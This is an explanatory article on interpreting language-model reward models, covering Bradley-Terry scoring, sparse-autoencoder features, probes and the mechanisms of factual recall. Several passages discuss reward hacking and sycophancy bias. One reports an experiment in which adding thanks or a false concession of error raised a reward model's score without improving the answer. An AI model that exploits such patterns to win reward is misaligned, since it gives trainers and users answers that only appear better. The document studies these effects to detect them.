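# Interpreting reward models that are language models, and the opacity of what they know

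## What a reward model is, and what it would mean to interpret one

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers to many thousands of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model has learned its scoring from people's judgements about which answers are better. Papers call the chatbot being trained the policy.

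Reward models are usually language models themselves. A developer takes a network that has already learned to predict text and converts it into a scorer. The scorer keeps most of what the network had learned, including many facts about the world, and any of that may affect the score. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, warn that the data behind reward models are large, noisy and uneven, and that a scorer can pick up habits from them that nobody intended, such as a preference for flattery. A model trained on its scores then learns those habits too. Interpreting a reward model means finding out what it rewards and on what basis, ideally before another model is trained on its scores.

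### From language model to scorer

An ordinary language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. The new layer usually takes the network's internal numbers at the last token of the answer, by which point the network has processed the whole text, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Everything beneath the new layer comes from the original language model, though the next round of training usually adjusts it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion weights.

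The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale. The developer then needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices, and the standard one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

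$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e to the power of −1.5 is about 0.22, so the model gives a probability of 1/1.22, or 82%, that the person chose A. Training compares this prediction with the person's recorded choice. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training also adjusts the two scores about four and a half times as strongly after an unexpected choice of B as after an expected choice of A. Developers mostly train on the data only once, because repetition leads the model to memorise particular pairs.

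Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the prediction is still 82%. Training therefore never fixes the zero point of the scale, and since the two answers in a pair share a prompt, the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score over the tokens that all ten share was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another, but this doesn't show that the first model applies a stricter standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by how often it picks the right answer in pairs it has not seen,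 how well its probabilities match real choices and what behaviour it produces downstream, rather than treating its raw score as a measurement.

### Where these scorers stand in 2026

Reward can come from sources other than a network with one output, and several developers who publish their recipes have moved away from such networks. Where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, they compare it with a known solution or run tests. For open-ended tasks, many now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a judge model grade each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the grades combine into one number. A judge model is a language model that keeps its word-predicting layer and gives its verdict in text. Papers often call it a generative reward model, particularly when it has had extra training for the job.

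*Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives each answer a single score, that NVIDIA built from a language model with 72 billion parameters. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), NVIDIA replaced it with a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models altogether, and the model being trained also acts as the judge. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines automatic checkers with a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference.

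*GLM-5* (2026) reports keeping a trained scorer alongside rules and judges because the scorer's signal is steady and makes training efficient. According to the paper, the scorer is more open than judges to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns a higher score through superficial patterns without getting better at the task, but judges give noisier grades. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also cites a lower risk of reward hacking as a reason to prefer judges.

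Direct comparisons are less one-sided. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-number models did better than judges at 7 to 8 billion weights but gained little by 70 billion, while judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. For *RRC* (2026), researchers trained one scorer of each kind from the same 3-billion-weight model and the same preference pairs. The judge was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers used the scores for reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell from outside how far the best-known chatbots still depend on single-number reward models, because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, the companies behind the most complex models no longer release full details of their training. Switching to judges would not solve the problem of stored knowledge, since a judge is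 also a language model and draws on the same kind of memory.

### The parts of the network and the tools for reading them

Most reward models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding its output. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which introduces a software library for looking inside reward models, uses a model from the developer Skywork with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, so the list for "she" can take in something about the person the word refers to. The MLP processes each token separately, and much of a model's factual knowledge appears to be stored there.

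The final scoring layer multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers at the last position by a weight and adds up the results. Those 4,096 weights are the reward direction, and they are a tiny part of a network of eight billion weights. The case for interpreting reward models from the inside starts from them, because the rest of the network must already have computed whatever the score reflects about an answer.

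Researchers have several tools for examining these numbers. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from them, such as whether an answer is polite. Probes are fast enough to use as graders. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe on a 1.7-billion-weight model graded in about a tenth of the time an 8-billion-weight judge took, and the model trained on the probe's grades scored higher on a science benchmark, 0.643 against 0.594.

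A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise, and nobody has to name the property in advance. The rewriting loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced internal numbers of GPT-4 with their reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

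Two further tools, attribution and activation patching, measure how a component affects the score. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much each component's output adds to the score, which is called its attribution. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one answer, replaces one component's output with its output on another answer, and measures how much the score changes. A preference pair provides the two answers. Attribution and patching can disagree because a component may add little to the score directly but still change what later components do.

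### Four meanings of "interpreted"

Someone who claims to have interpreted a reward model may mean any of four things, and they do not come as a package.

Someone who claims to have interpreted a reward model may mean that they can predict its scores. Given two new answers, they can tell which one the model will score higher, and perhaps by how much. This claim can be tested on new pairs of answers. But predicting the scores doesn't require understanding the model, because a second network that imitates it could predict them very well and be just as opaque.

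An interpreter may also put a reward model's preferences into words. Sodhi and colleagues trained a language model to write rubrics, and rewarded it for rubrics that led a judge model to make the same choices as the reward model. According to one rubric, for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, concrete results were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present, which is useful for a developer to know. But judges given rubrics for that reward model agreed with it on only about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin-flipping, so a description can be accurate and still miss many of the model's choices.

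A third kind of claim concerns representation, or what information the network's activations contain. If a probe can predict from the residual stream whether an answer contains a factual error, then the information is there, though the score may or may not depend on it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and a network can carry information it doesn't use.

The most demanding claim is about mechanism, meaning how the weights compute the score step by step. Complete explanations of this kind are mostly of very small networks. For example, researchers trained a small transformer to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and later worked out that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they could not have inferred from its correct answers alone. Sparse autoencoders do not explain the mechanism by themselves, because they describe the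 numbers that pass through the network rather than how the weights compute them.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Knowing a reward model's mechanisms matters in practice because fresh test pairs tend to resemble the training pairs, but a chatbot in training drifts towards whatever scores well and may end up writing answers unlike any that a tester thought to try. An account of how the reward model computes its score might apply to those answers as well.

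### Earlier work on small reward functions

Reward functions used to be small enough to inspect in full. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) studies an agent that moves around a ten-by-ten grid. In the simplest case, the agent earns 1 at the top right corner and nothing anywhere else. The same goal can also be expressed by a far more confusing reward, which assigns every square s an arbitrary value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole route, the additions cancel except for the value of the starting square. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the ranking of its strategies stays the same.

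Jenner and Gleave used this trick in reverse. Their program searched for the values of Φ that made a given reward as sparse or as smooth as possible, then drew the result as a heat map. When they started from rewards they had deliberately scrambled, even with random values, the program recovered something close to the single bright corner. Rewards that an algorithm had learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and a similar test on a simulated car suggested that the leftover noise was real error in what the algorithm had learned.

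Little of this applies to reward models that score language. RLHF usually treats a complete answer as one move, so the trick can only shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, which has no effect in the Bradley-Terry formula. The heat map is also infeasible because there are too many possible answers. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer to a question, which meant about 128,000 answers for the models built on Llama 3. There would be about 16 billion two-token answers.

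### A fact about an athlete

A prompt might ask which sport LeBron James is famous for, with two answers that are identical except that one says basketball and the other says baseball. The reward model can't use tone or layout to tell them apart. To score them on truth, it has to retrieve a stored fact about James, a step that researchers call factual recall. That fact can come from the original language model, so the preference pairs need never have mentioned him. Developers want rewards to reflect such differences. *GLM-5*, for example, lists factual errors and hallucinated knowledge among the faults that training should reduce first.

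A higher score for "basketball" would not prove that recall took place. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue common words, so the scorer might simply favour the more frequent word. Repeating the test with athletes from other sports would help to rule that out. If the scorer passes, a tester can predict its choices and report that it rewards true statements about athletes, and a probe may well find the sport in the residual stream. But the scorer is rewarding agreement with the facts stored in the network, so where a stored fact is wrong, it will give the false answer the higher score. To predict where that happens, one would want to trace how the weights get from a name to a sport, which nobody can yet do in full.

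Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Some believe people can learn to interpret the internals of reward models, and more easily than those of text generators, because everything in a reward model leads to a single number. Others suspect that stored knowledge has no readable mechanism, in which case the path from James to basketball will never reduce to steps a person could follow. A third group thinks it is enough to test how a reward model scores different responses, since it affects the trained model only through its scores. And some would rather build reward models from named parts, such as separate scores for accuracy and tone, than decipher an opaque one afterwards.

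## The view that reward models are easier to read than text generators

Much of the case for interpreting the internals of reward models rests on how little these models output. A reward model gives only one score to explain. A text generator scores tens of thousands of candidates for each token it writes, so anyone explaining one of its sentences has to choose which word to explain and which alternatives to compare it with.

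Nadaf gives two further reasons why reward models should be easier to study. The reward direction is fixed, so researchers can measure everything inside the network against the same set of weights. Preference pairs also provide ready-made comparisons, whereas researchers studying a text generator often have to write matched inputs themselves.

On this view, people know little about the insides of reward models mainly because they have lacked the tools. The standard tools for looking inside language models end by converting internal numbers into scores for words, and a reward model no longer has the layer that does this. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, uses the reward direction instead.

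### Splitting the score into parts

Call the final residual stream at the last token h, the reward direction w, and a constant that the scoring layer adds b. The score r is then

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where the dot stands for the scoring layer's weighted sum. The stream h starts as e, the numbers that represent the token before any layer has processed it, and each layer l adds its attention output, a_l, and its MLP output, m_l:

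$$h = e + \sum_{l} (a_l + m_l)$$

Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each part by w and then adding, so the score splits up in the same way:

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{l} (w \cdot a_l + w \cdot m_l) + b$$

In a model with 32 layers, this makes 65 contributions plus the constant, which cancels when a researcher compares two answers. Stopping the sum partway gives a running score, which is the score the answer would get if the scoring layer were applied to the stream at that depth. The network also rescales the stream just before the scoring layer. Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of w, which simplifies the arithmetic but puts the running scores on a slightly different scale from the final score.

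A contribution from layer 20 has a size but no meaning that a person could recognise. For that, Nadaf turns to a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the stream as a constant c plus a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and a number f_i for how active it is on the text at hand. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$r \approx \sum_{i} f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot c + b$$

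The quantity w · d_i is how much the score changes for each unit of the feature's activity. It is the same for every text, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

Suppose an "apology" feature has a weight of −0.4 and a "cites a source" feature has a weight of 0.9. An answer with an activation of 3 on the first and 2 on the second gets 3 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.9 = 0.6 from these two features. A competing answer with the same apology but no source gets −1.2. The difference is 1.8, so with everything else equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 86% probability that a person prefers the answer with the source. If real features were this simple, a developer could learn the model's preferences from a list of features and their weights.

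Nadaf has proposed this breakdown into features but not yet carried it out, so it is not yet known whether a few features would account for most of the score. The autoencoder only approximates the stream, so the breakdown also omits part of the score whenever the autoencoder's errors lie along the reward direction. *IR³* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained with an additional penalty for errors in that direction, which encourages it to use its dictionary for features that affect the score. Its researchers call the resulting list of contributions a scorecard.

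### Where the preference appears

Nadaf read two reward models layer by layer, both built from versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. One was the Skywork model. The other, ArmoRM, produces 19 separate scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Each model scored about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public test set, with 200 pairs each on helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 on verbosity. For every pair, Nadaf recorded how far through the network the gap between the two responses' running scores first reached half its final size.

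In Skywork this happened around layer 29 of 32, about 90% of the way through, for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM the average ranged from 64% for correctness to 78% for safety, and individual pairs varied much more. Nadaf considers the Skywork result consistent with a single overall preference that the network assembles near its output. But a running score reflects only information that already lies along the reward direction. An earlier layer could have computed which answer is better and stored the result in another direction, which later layers then converted.

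The ArmoRM figures are harder to interpret because the model has 19 scores, each with its own reward direction. Nadaf used the average of these directions, but the model weights them differently for each prompt, so some of the variation between pairs may come from the averaging.

The last layers also contribute most of the score. On helpfulness, safety and correctness, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs in both models. In Skywork, the MLP before it was among the top ten just as consistently, while ArmoRM's other large contributors varied more from pair to pair. For one Skywork pair on helpfulness, the last three MLPs contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points.

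Nearly the same components contribute most directly to Skywork's score whatever a pair is about. Nadaf compared the lists of top contributors for the four kinds of pair, measuring overlap as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was between 0.82 and 1.00 in Skywork and between 0.43 and 0.67 in ArmoRM. A list of Skywork's top contributors is therefore not enough to tell a reward for safety from a reward for correctness. These readings take only about ten seconds per pair, but they measure each component's direct contribution, which in Nadaf's test did not predict which components the score depended on.

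### The first feature studies

Researchers began looking for recognisable features some years before reward-lens. In an early attempt, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used very small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 410 million weights. They looked for a trace of the reward inside text generators that had already gone through RLHF, rather than in a separate reward model.

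In one experiment, the reward was a table of words, with points for "happy" and deductions for "angry". The researchers trained two autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer and kept the features that appeared in both, since the rest might be accidents of training. GPT-4 then described each feature. Words with large positive or negative values in the table were more prominent in the descriptions after RLHF than before.

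A second experiment rewarded a model for continuing film reviews cheerfully. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in the trained model as detecting opinions about films, but it described 13 of 50 in the original model in much the same way. The researchers had used only film reviews to activate the features, and they suspected that this was why film reviews came up so often. They concluded that they could not show the model had internalised its reward.

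In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs studied a reward model, also called a preference model, with 7 billion weights. Riggs applied an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to each of six layers. From roughly 155,000 preference pairs, Riggs then took the 2,000 on which the model's two scores differed most and looked for the features responsible.

Removing every feature in turn and rescoring the answers would have been slow, so Riggs first estimated each feature's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the feature becomes more active. This narrowed each dictionary to 300 candidates. Riggs then removed those one at a time and measured the actual change in the score. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every feature.

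Features for "I don't know", repeated text and pieces of web addresses lowered the score. When Riggs removed the "I don't know" feature from one answer, the answer's score rose from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for exchanging thanks and admitting a mistake raised the score.

With this list, Riggs could make an answer score well without improving it. On a question about the capital of France, the model scored the correct answer higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added than without it. The score also rose a great deal when the assistant declared that it was wrong and the user was right. The same trick worked on questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

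The features explained only part of these effects. If they had been the whole cause, removing them would have lowered each padded answer's score to that of the plain one. Removing four features connected with thanks did this for only two of about a dozen padded versions. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not eliminate the penalty for web addresses. Riggs also found features that responded to the names of famous people and films, but could not use them to raise a score and came to suspect that they actually responded to items in a list.

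Commenters doubted how far the study applied to better reward models. The model was built on GPT-J, a language model from 2021. One commenter guessed that it was too weak and had learned silly habits, and would have been very surprised to find them in the reward model behind ChatGPT. Riggs agreed that the model was poor at separating good answers from bad ones. Another commenter used a simple word count to search the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address, against 199 in which only the preferred answer did. The model had therefore learned a real pattern in its data.

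One commenter asked whether the autoencoders were necessary. AI developers already look through high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and edit an answer to check the guess. Riggs replied that features help separate an intended change from accidental ones, such as a lost full stop, but did not test the two approaches against each other.

### Stronger reward models

Later studies have found recognisable features in much better reward models, most clearly for style. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined six reward models with 8 billion weights, one of them from Skywork. They generated 500 answers in two versions with the same wording, one plain and one with formatting such as headings and bold type, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. One of these features responded to the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text.

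The researchers then switched off the ten strongest formatting features and tested the models on pairs in which the wrong answer was better formatted. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, and from 47.3% to 56.5% for Skywork. It fell by 5.1 points on pairs in which the right answer was better formatted, because the models had lost a shortcut that worked there. For comparison, the researchers subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the models' internal numbers, without the autoencoder. Overall accuracy then fell to between 48% and 60%, not far from guessing. In those internal numbers, formatting seems to be mixed up with much of what the model uses to judge content.

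Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found something similar for individual neurons. They looked for the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with an answer's length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other surface properties. Their method needed under 2% of the neurons, most of them in early layers. This is compatible with Nadaf's finding that preferences appear late, since early layers may detect bold type and the last layers may use it to set the score.

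In practice, however, the features that researchers can read most reliably are far from the layers that compute the score. Sun and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders trained on the original language model. These reproduced the reward models' activations well up to layer 9, but their errors grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, probably because reward training had changed those layers most. Riggs had already trained autoencoders on the reward model itself and still found those for later layers worse and harder to interpret. One response, proposed in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), is to build the autoencoder into the reward model from the start.

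In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked further into the network for something more meaningful than formatting. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion weights on pairs about safety, then trained autoencoders on the models' internal numbers three-quarters of the way through the network. They ranked the 16,384 features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. The highest-ranked feature responded to content that engaged in or promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

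To check whether these features tracked safety, the researchers used them to choose which training pairs to corrupt. They swapped the labels on the 5% of pairs in which the features most favoured the chosen answer, then trained a new 1-billion-weight reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat stayed around 90. Swapping the labels on a random 5% had almost no effect on safety. Swapping them on the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered safety to 77.7, but also lowered chat to 57.5. The features had evidently picked out pairs specifically about safety, which is good evidence that the features were described correctly, although the experiment tested what a new model learned from the training data and not how the original one computed its scores.

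Sparse features can also reveal fragile judgements. For *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich had GPT-4o reword pairs of answers, without changing their meaning, until a reward model reversed its preference. They then trained classifiers to tell the reworded pairs from the originals. For a newer 8-billion-weight Skywork model, a classifier using raw internal numbers was right 51% of the time on conversations about harmlessness, compared with 95% for one using sparse features. Some of that success may come from recognising GPT-4o's phrasing.

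Repairing the judgements was harder. Suppressing the features that rewording had activated most restored the Skywork model's correct preference on only about 30% of the reversed pairs, and lowered its accuracy on a general benchmark from 87% to 81%. A learned correction to the score avoided this drop but repaired only about a fifth of the pairs.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, three of them from the newer Skywork series. They worked at the final layer, where the scoring layer gets its input. To find a direction for hedging, for instance, they took the average internal numbers for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" and subtracted the average for the same answers stated directly. They then removed that direction from the internal numbers and scored the answers again.

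The models penalised hedged answers heavily, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Removing the direction reduced this penalty in all five models, and the method also reduced biases related to an answer's length and position. It was much less effective against sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers think these biases are too entangled with other qualities for a single direction to capture.

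Even where a direction exists, its label may be too narrow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploited a reward model through length occupied nearly the same region of its internal numbers as those that used flattery. A detector trained on either kind also caught the other. Someone who had found the region using long answers might reasonably have labeled it "length" without suspecting that it also covered flattery.

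### Probing for separate qualities

A developer would also want to know whether a reward model registers qualities such as correctness. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final internal numbers of existing reward models, which the scoring layer also uses. They trained one probe for each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked high on all six. When each quality had three grades, probes on one of the best models graded harmlessness with 87.3% accuracy but correctness with only 51.5%.

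The researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. The better a probe could detect a quality in a reward model's internal numbers, the more often its chatbot won comparisons on that quality, with correlations all above 0.8. But more training data would tend to improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward model's score relied on the information the probe found.

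Huo and colleagues then tried to identify the qualities behind individual scores. For each quality, they grouped labelled answers by grade and calculated the model's typical internal numbers for each group. If an answer's numbers were close to a group's, they took this as a sign that its score depended on that quality. For example, a question about making a pipe bomb was close to the groups for harmlessness. This is weak evidence, because an answer can resemble harmful ones without losing points for it.

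Some answers were far from every group, and the researchers concluded that the basis for those answers' scores remained uncertain. They suspected these scores were also less trustworthy, so they repeated the chatbot's training without them. The chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting version when trained this way, 57.3% when trained on every score, and 54.3% when the researchers discarded the same number of scores at random.

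## The view that stored knowledge may have no readable mechanism

Most features that researchers have found in reward models concern an answer's style or harmfulness. Stored facts, such as which sport LeBron James plays, may be much harder to trace. Some researchers doubt that people will ever be able to follow the steps a network takes to retrieve them, even though probes can find the result in its activations.

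The evidence for this view comes from text generators and from small networks that researchers trained or built for the purpose. This evidence applies to reward models only to the extent that they share the weights and design of the language models they came from.

### From editing facts to tracing them

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the result through a simple function that suppresses negative values, and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to what remains. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers act as a memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in the text and its outgoing weights supply the information stored for that pattern. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai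 et al., 2022) reported neurons tied to particular facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues traced facts to MLP layers in the middle of the network and rewrote individual facts by changing the weights there.

A successful edit does not show where the network had stored the fact. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that an edit can work in a place where the network doesn't store the fact, perhaps because it adds a stronger fact that overrides the old one. Editing many facts at once also works poorly. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues changed 10% of the facts in a small transformer, and the best earlier methods scored as low as about 30% on a measure that rewards changing the intended facts and leaving the others alone.

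Geva and colleagues described factual recall as a three-step process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Given the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", early MLP layers add facts about James to the residual stream at the last token of his name. Attention carries the relation, "plays the sport of", to the end of the prompt. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, then retrieve the matching fact from the name's position. Chughtai and colleagues found in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that this last step works by addition. Some heads raise the scores of facts about James regardless of the question, while others raise the scores of sports in general, and "basketball" scores highest because both groups contribute to it.

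Neither account explains how the early MLP layers get from a name to the facts about that person. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Fact Finding* (December 2023), and much of the current pessimism comes from that study.

### Five layers that know which sport

The researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, an openly available text generator with 2.8 billion weights. It was the smallest model they found that could name the sports of a large number of athletes. In each prompt, they gave the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then asked about another athlete in the same form. From a larger list, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, though some probably remained.

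They chose athletes because one part of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. The model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan" before it can retrieve the sport.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer to find where the lookup happened. A small number of attention heads contributed most to the predicted sport. The most important, in layer 16, mostly took its information from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be there already. They built a probe from this head's weights and the model's output weights for the three sports, and it classified 98% of the athletes correctly. The probe was already right about 90% of the time when they applied it after layer 6.

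They then removed the text before the name and attention from layer 2 onwards. Each removal made little difference, and with both gone, the probe was still right 85% of the time at layer 6. For two-token names, they could also reduce the first two layers to the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the first name and one for the surname.

Five MLP layers remained, numbered 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total. Google DeepMind reports that this stack recalled the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names. The researchers had isolated a working lookup from a real language model, and then tried to explain how it worked.

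### Two hypotheses about the lookup

This is difficult because the stack starts from a sum. Suppose a neuron is meant to recognise basketball players and adds a fixed amount for each part of a name: 0.8 for "Michael", 0.6 for "Jordan", 0.5 for "Tim" and 0.7 for "Duncan". It fires when the total exceeds 1. Michael Jordan scores 1.4 and Tim Duncan 1.2, so the neuron correctly fires for both. But it also fires for Michael Duncan, who scores 1.5, and Tim Jordan, who scores 1.1. Choosing other amounts wouldn't help. The two invented names use the same four parts as the two real ones, so each pair has the same combined total. If both real names exceed the threshold, at least one invented name must too.

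One way round this is to have neurons that respond only to a particular combination, as an AND gate does in electronics. If is_Michael is 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and is_Jordan works in the same way for the surname, the neuron computes

$$\max(0,\ \text{is\_Michael} + \text{is\_Jordan} - 1)$$

A neuron for Michael Jordan would output 1 for his name and 0 for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the researchers supposed that each neuron responded to several names and each name activated several neurons. Each neuron would work directly from the name and output all the facts about the athlete in one step.

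The other hypothesis was hashing followed by lookup. A hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. The first few layers might do this to names, giving Michael Jordan a representation almost unrelated to those of other Michaels and other Jordans. Later layers could then use neurons that respond to a whole group of athletes, because the representations of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would no longer add up to the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

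### How the hypotheses fared

If AND gates produced the full result in one step, layers 2 to 6 would not need each other's outputs. The researchers tested this by cutting the connection between each pair of layers, so that the later layer received the earlier one's average output instead of its actual one. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This is not conclusive, because layer 2 might apply the same operation to every name, such as doubling the numbers that represent the surname, and later layers might simply rely on it.

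The next test used nine facts about Michael Jordan stored in the model, including his team, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. A neuron that detects his name should affect all nine. The researchers disabled neurons one at a time and recorded how each fact's probability changed. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and a year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

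They also measured where the AND was computed. Suppose a neuron's average activity is 5 for Michael Jordan, 2 for other Michaels, 2 for other Jordans and 1 for everyone else. If it only added up the parts of the name, its activity for Michael Jordan would be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The extra 2 is a response to the combination. For neurons that directly affected the layer-16 head, they measured how much of this extra response arose inside the neuron itself. The median was about 23%, so most of the combining had usually happened in earlier layers. They warned that this measurement involved many subjective choices, though the result held up when they varied them.

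Together, these tests are strong evidence against the AND-gate hypothesis. The hashing hypothesis did somewhat better, but the results don't fit a strict version of it. Under strict hashing, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance during the hashing layers and then improve suddenly, but accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Strict hashing should also treat familiar and unfamiliar names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for familiar names.

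However, the layers did break up the sum, as hashing requires. The researchers checked whether the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan still had the same sum as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards removing this relationship. The early layers may therefore partly hash a name while also adding some information about the sport. The study doesn't rule this out, but the researchers found it extremely hard to think of a result that would.

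### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. When the researchers fixed it at its average value, the model's prediction error on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, measured by the same kind of logarithmic penalty as in reward model training.

The neuron partly amplifies a result that earlier layers have already computed, since its incoming and outgoing weights point in similar directions. But when the researchers removed those directions from its input, it still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so it also seems to contribute to the lookup.

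The label "baseball" is only partly right. In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". Even if it responded only to baseball, most of the lookup would remain unexplained, because one would still need to know how the neuron picks out the right names from its inputs.

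### Where other models look up facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the sports probes on three larger models. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, much as in Pythia. But attention heads after layer 2 also affected how these models represented the sport, so the MLP layers alone may not perform the whole lookup.

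Other studies point to different layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* traced GPT-2 small's knowledge of which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play to the first MLP layer. *ACE* (2025) examined the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" in Qwen3-8B and found the strongest activity in much deeper layers, falling off only around layers 25 to 27.

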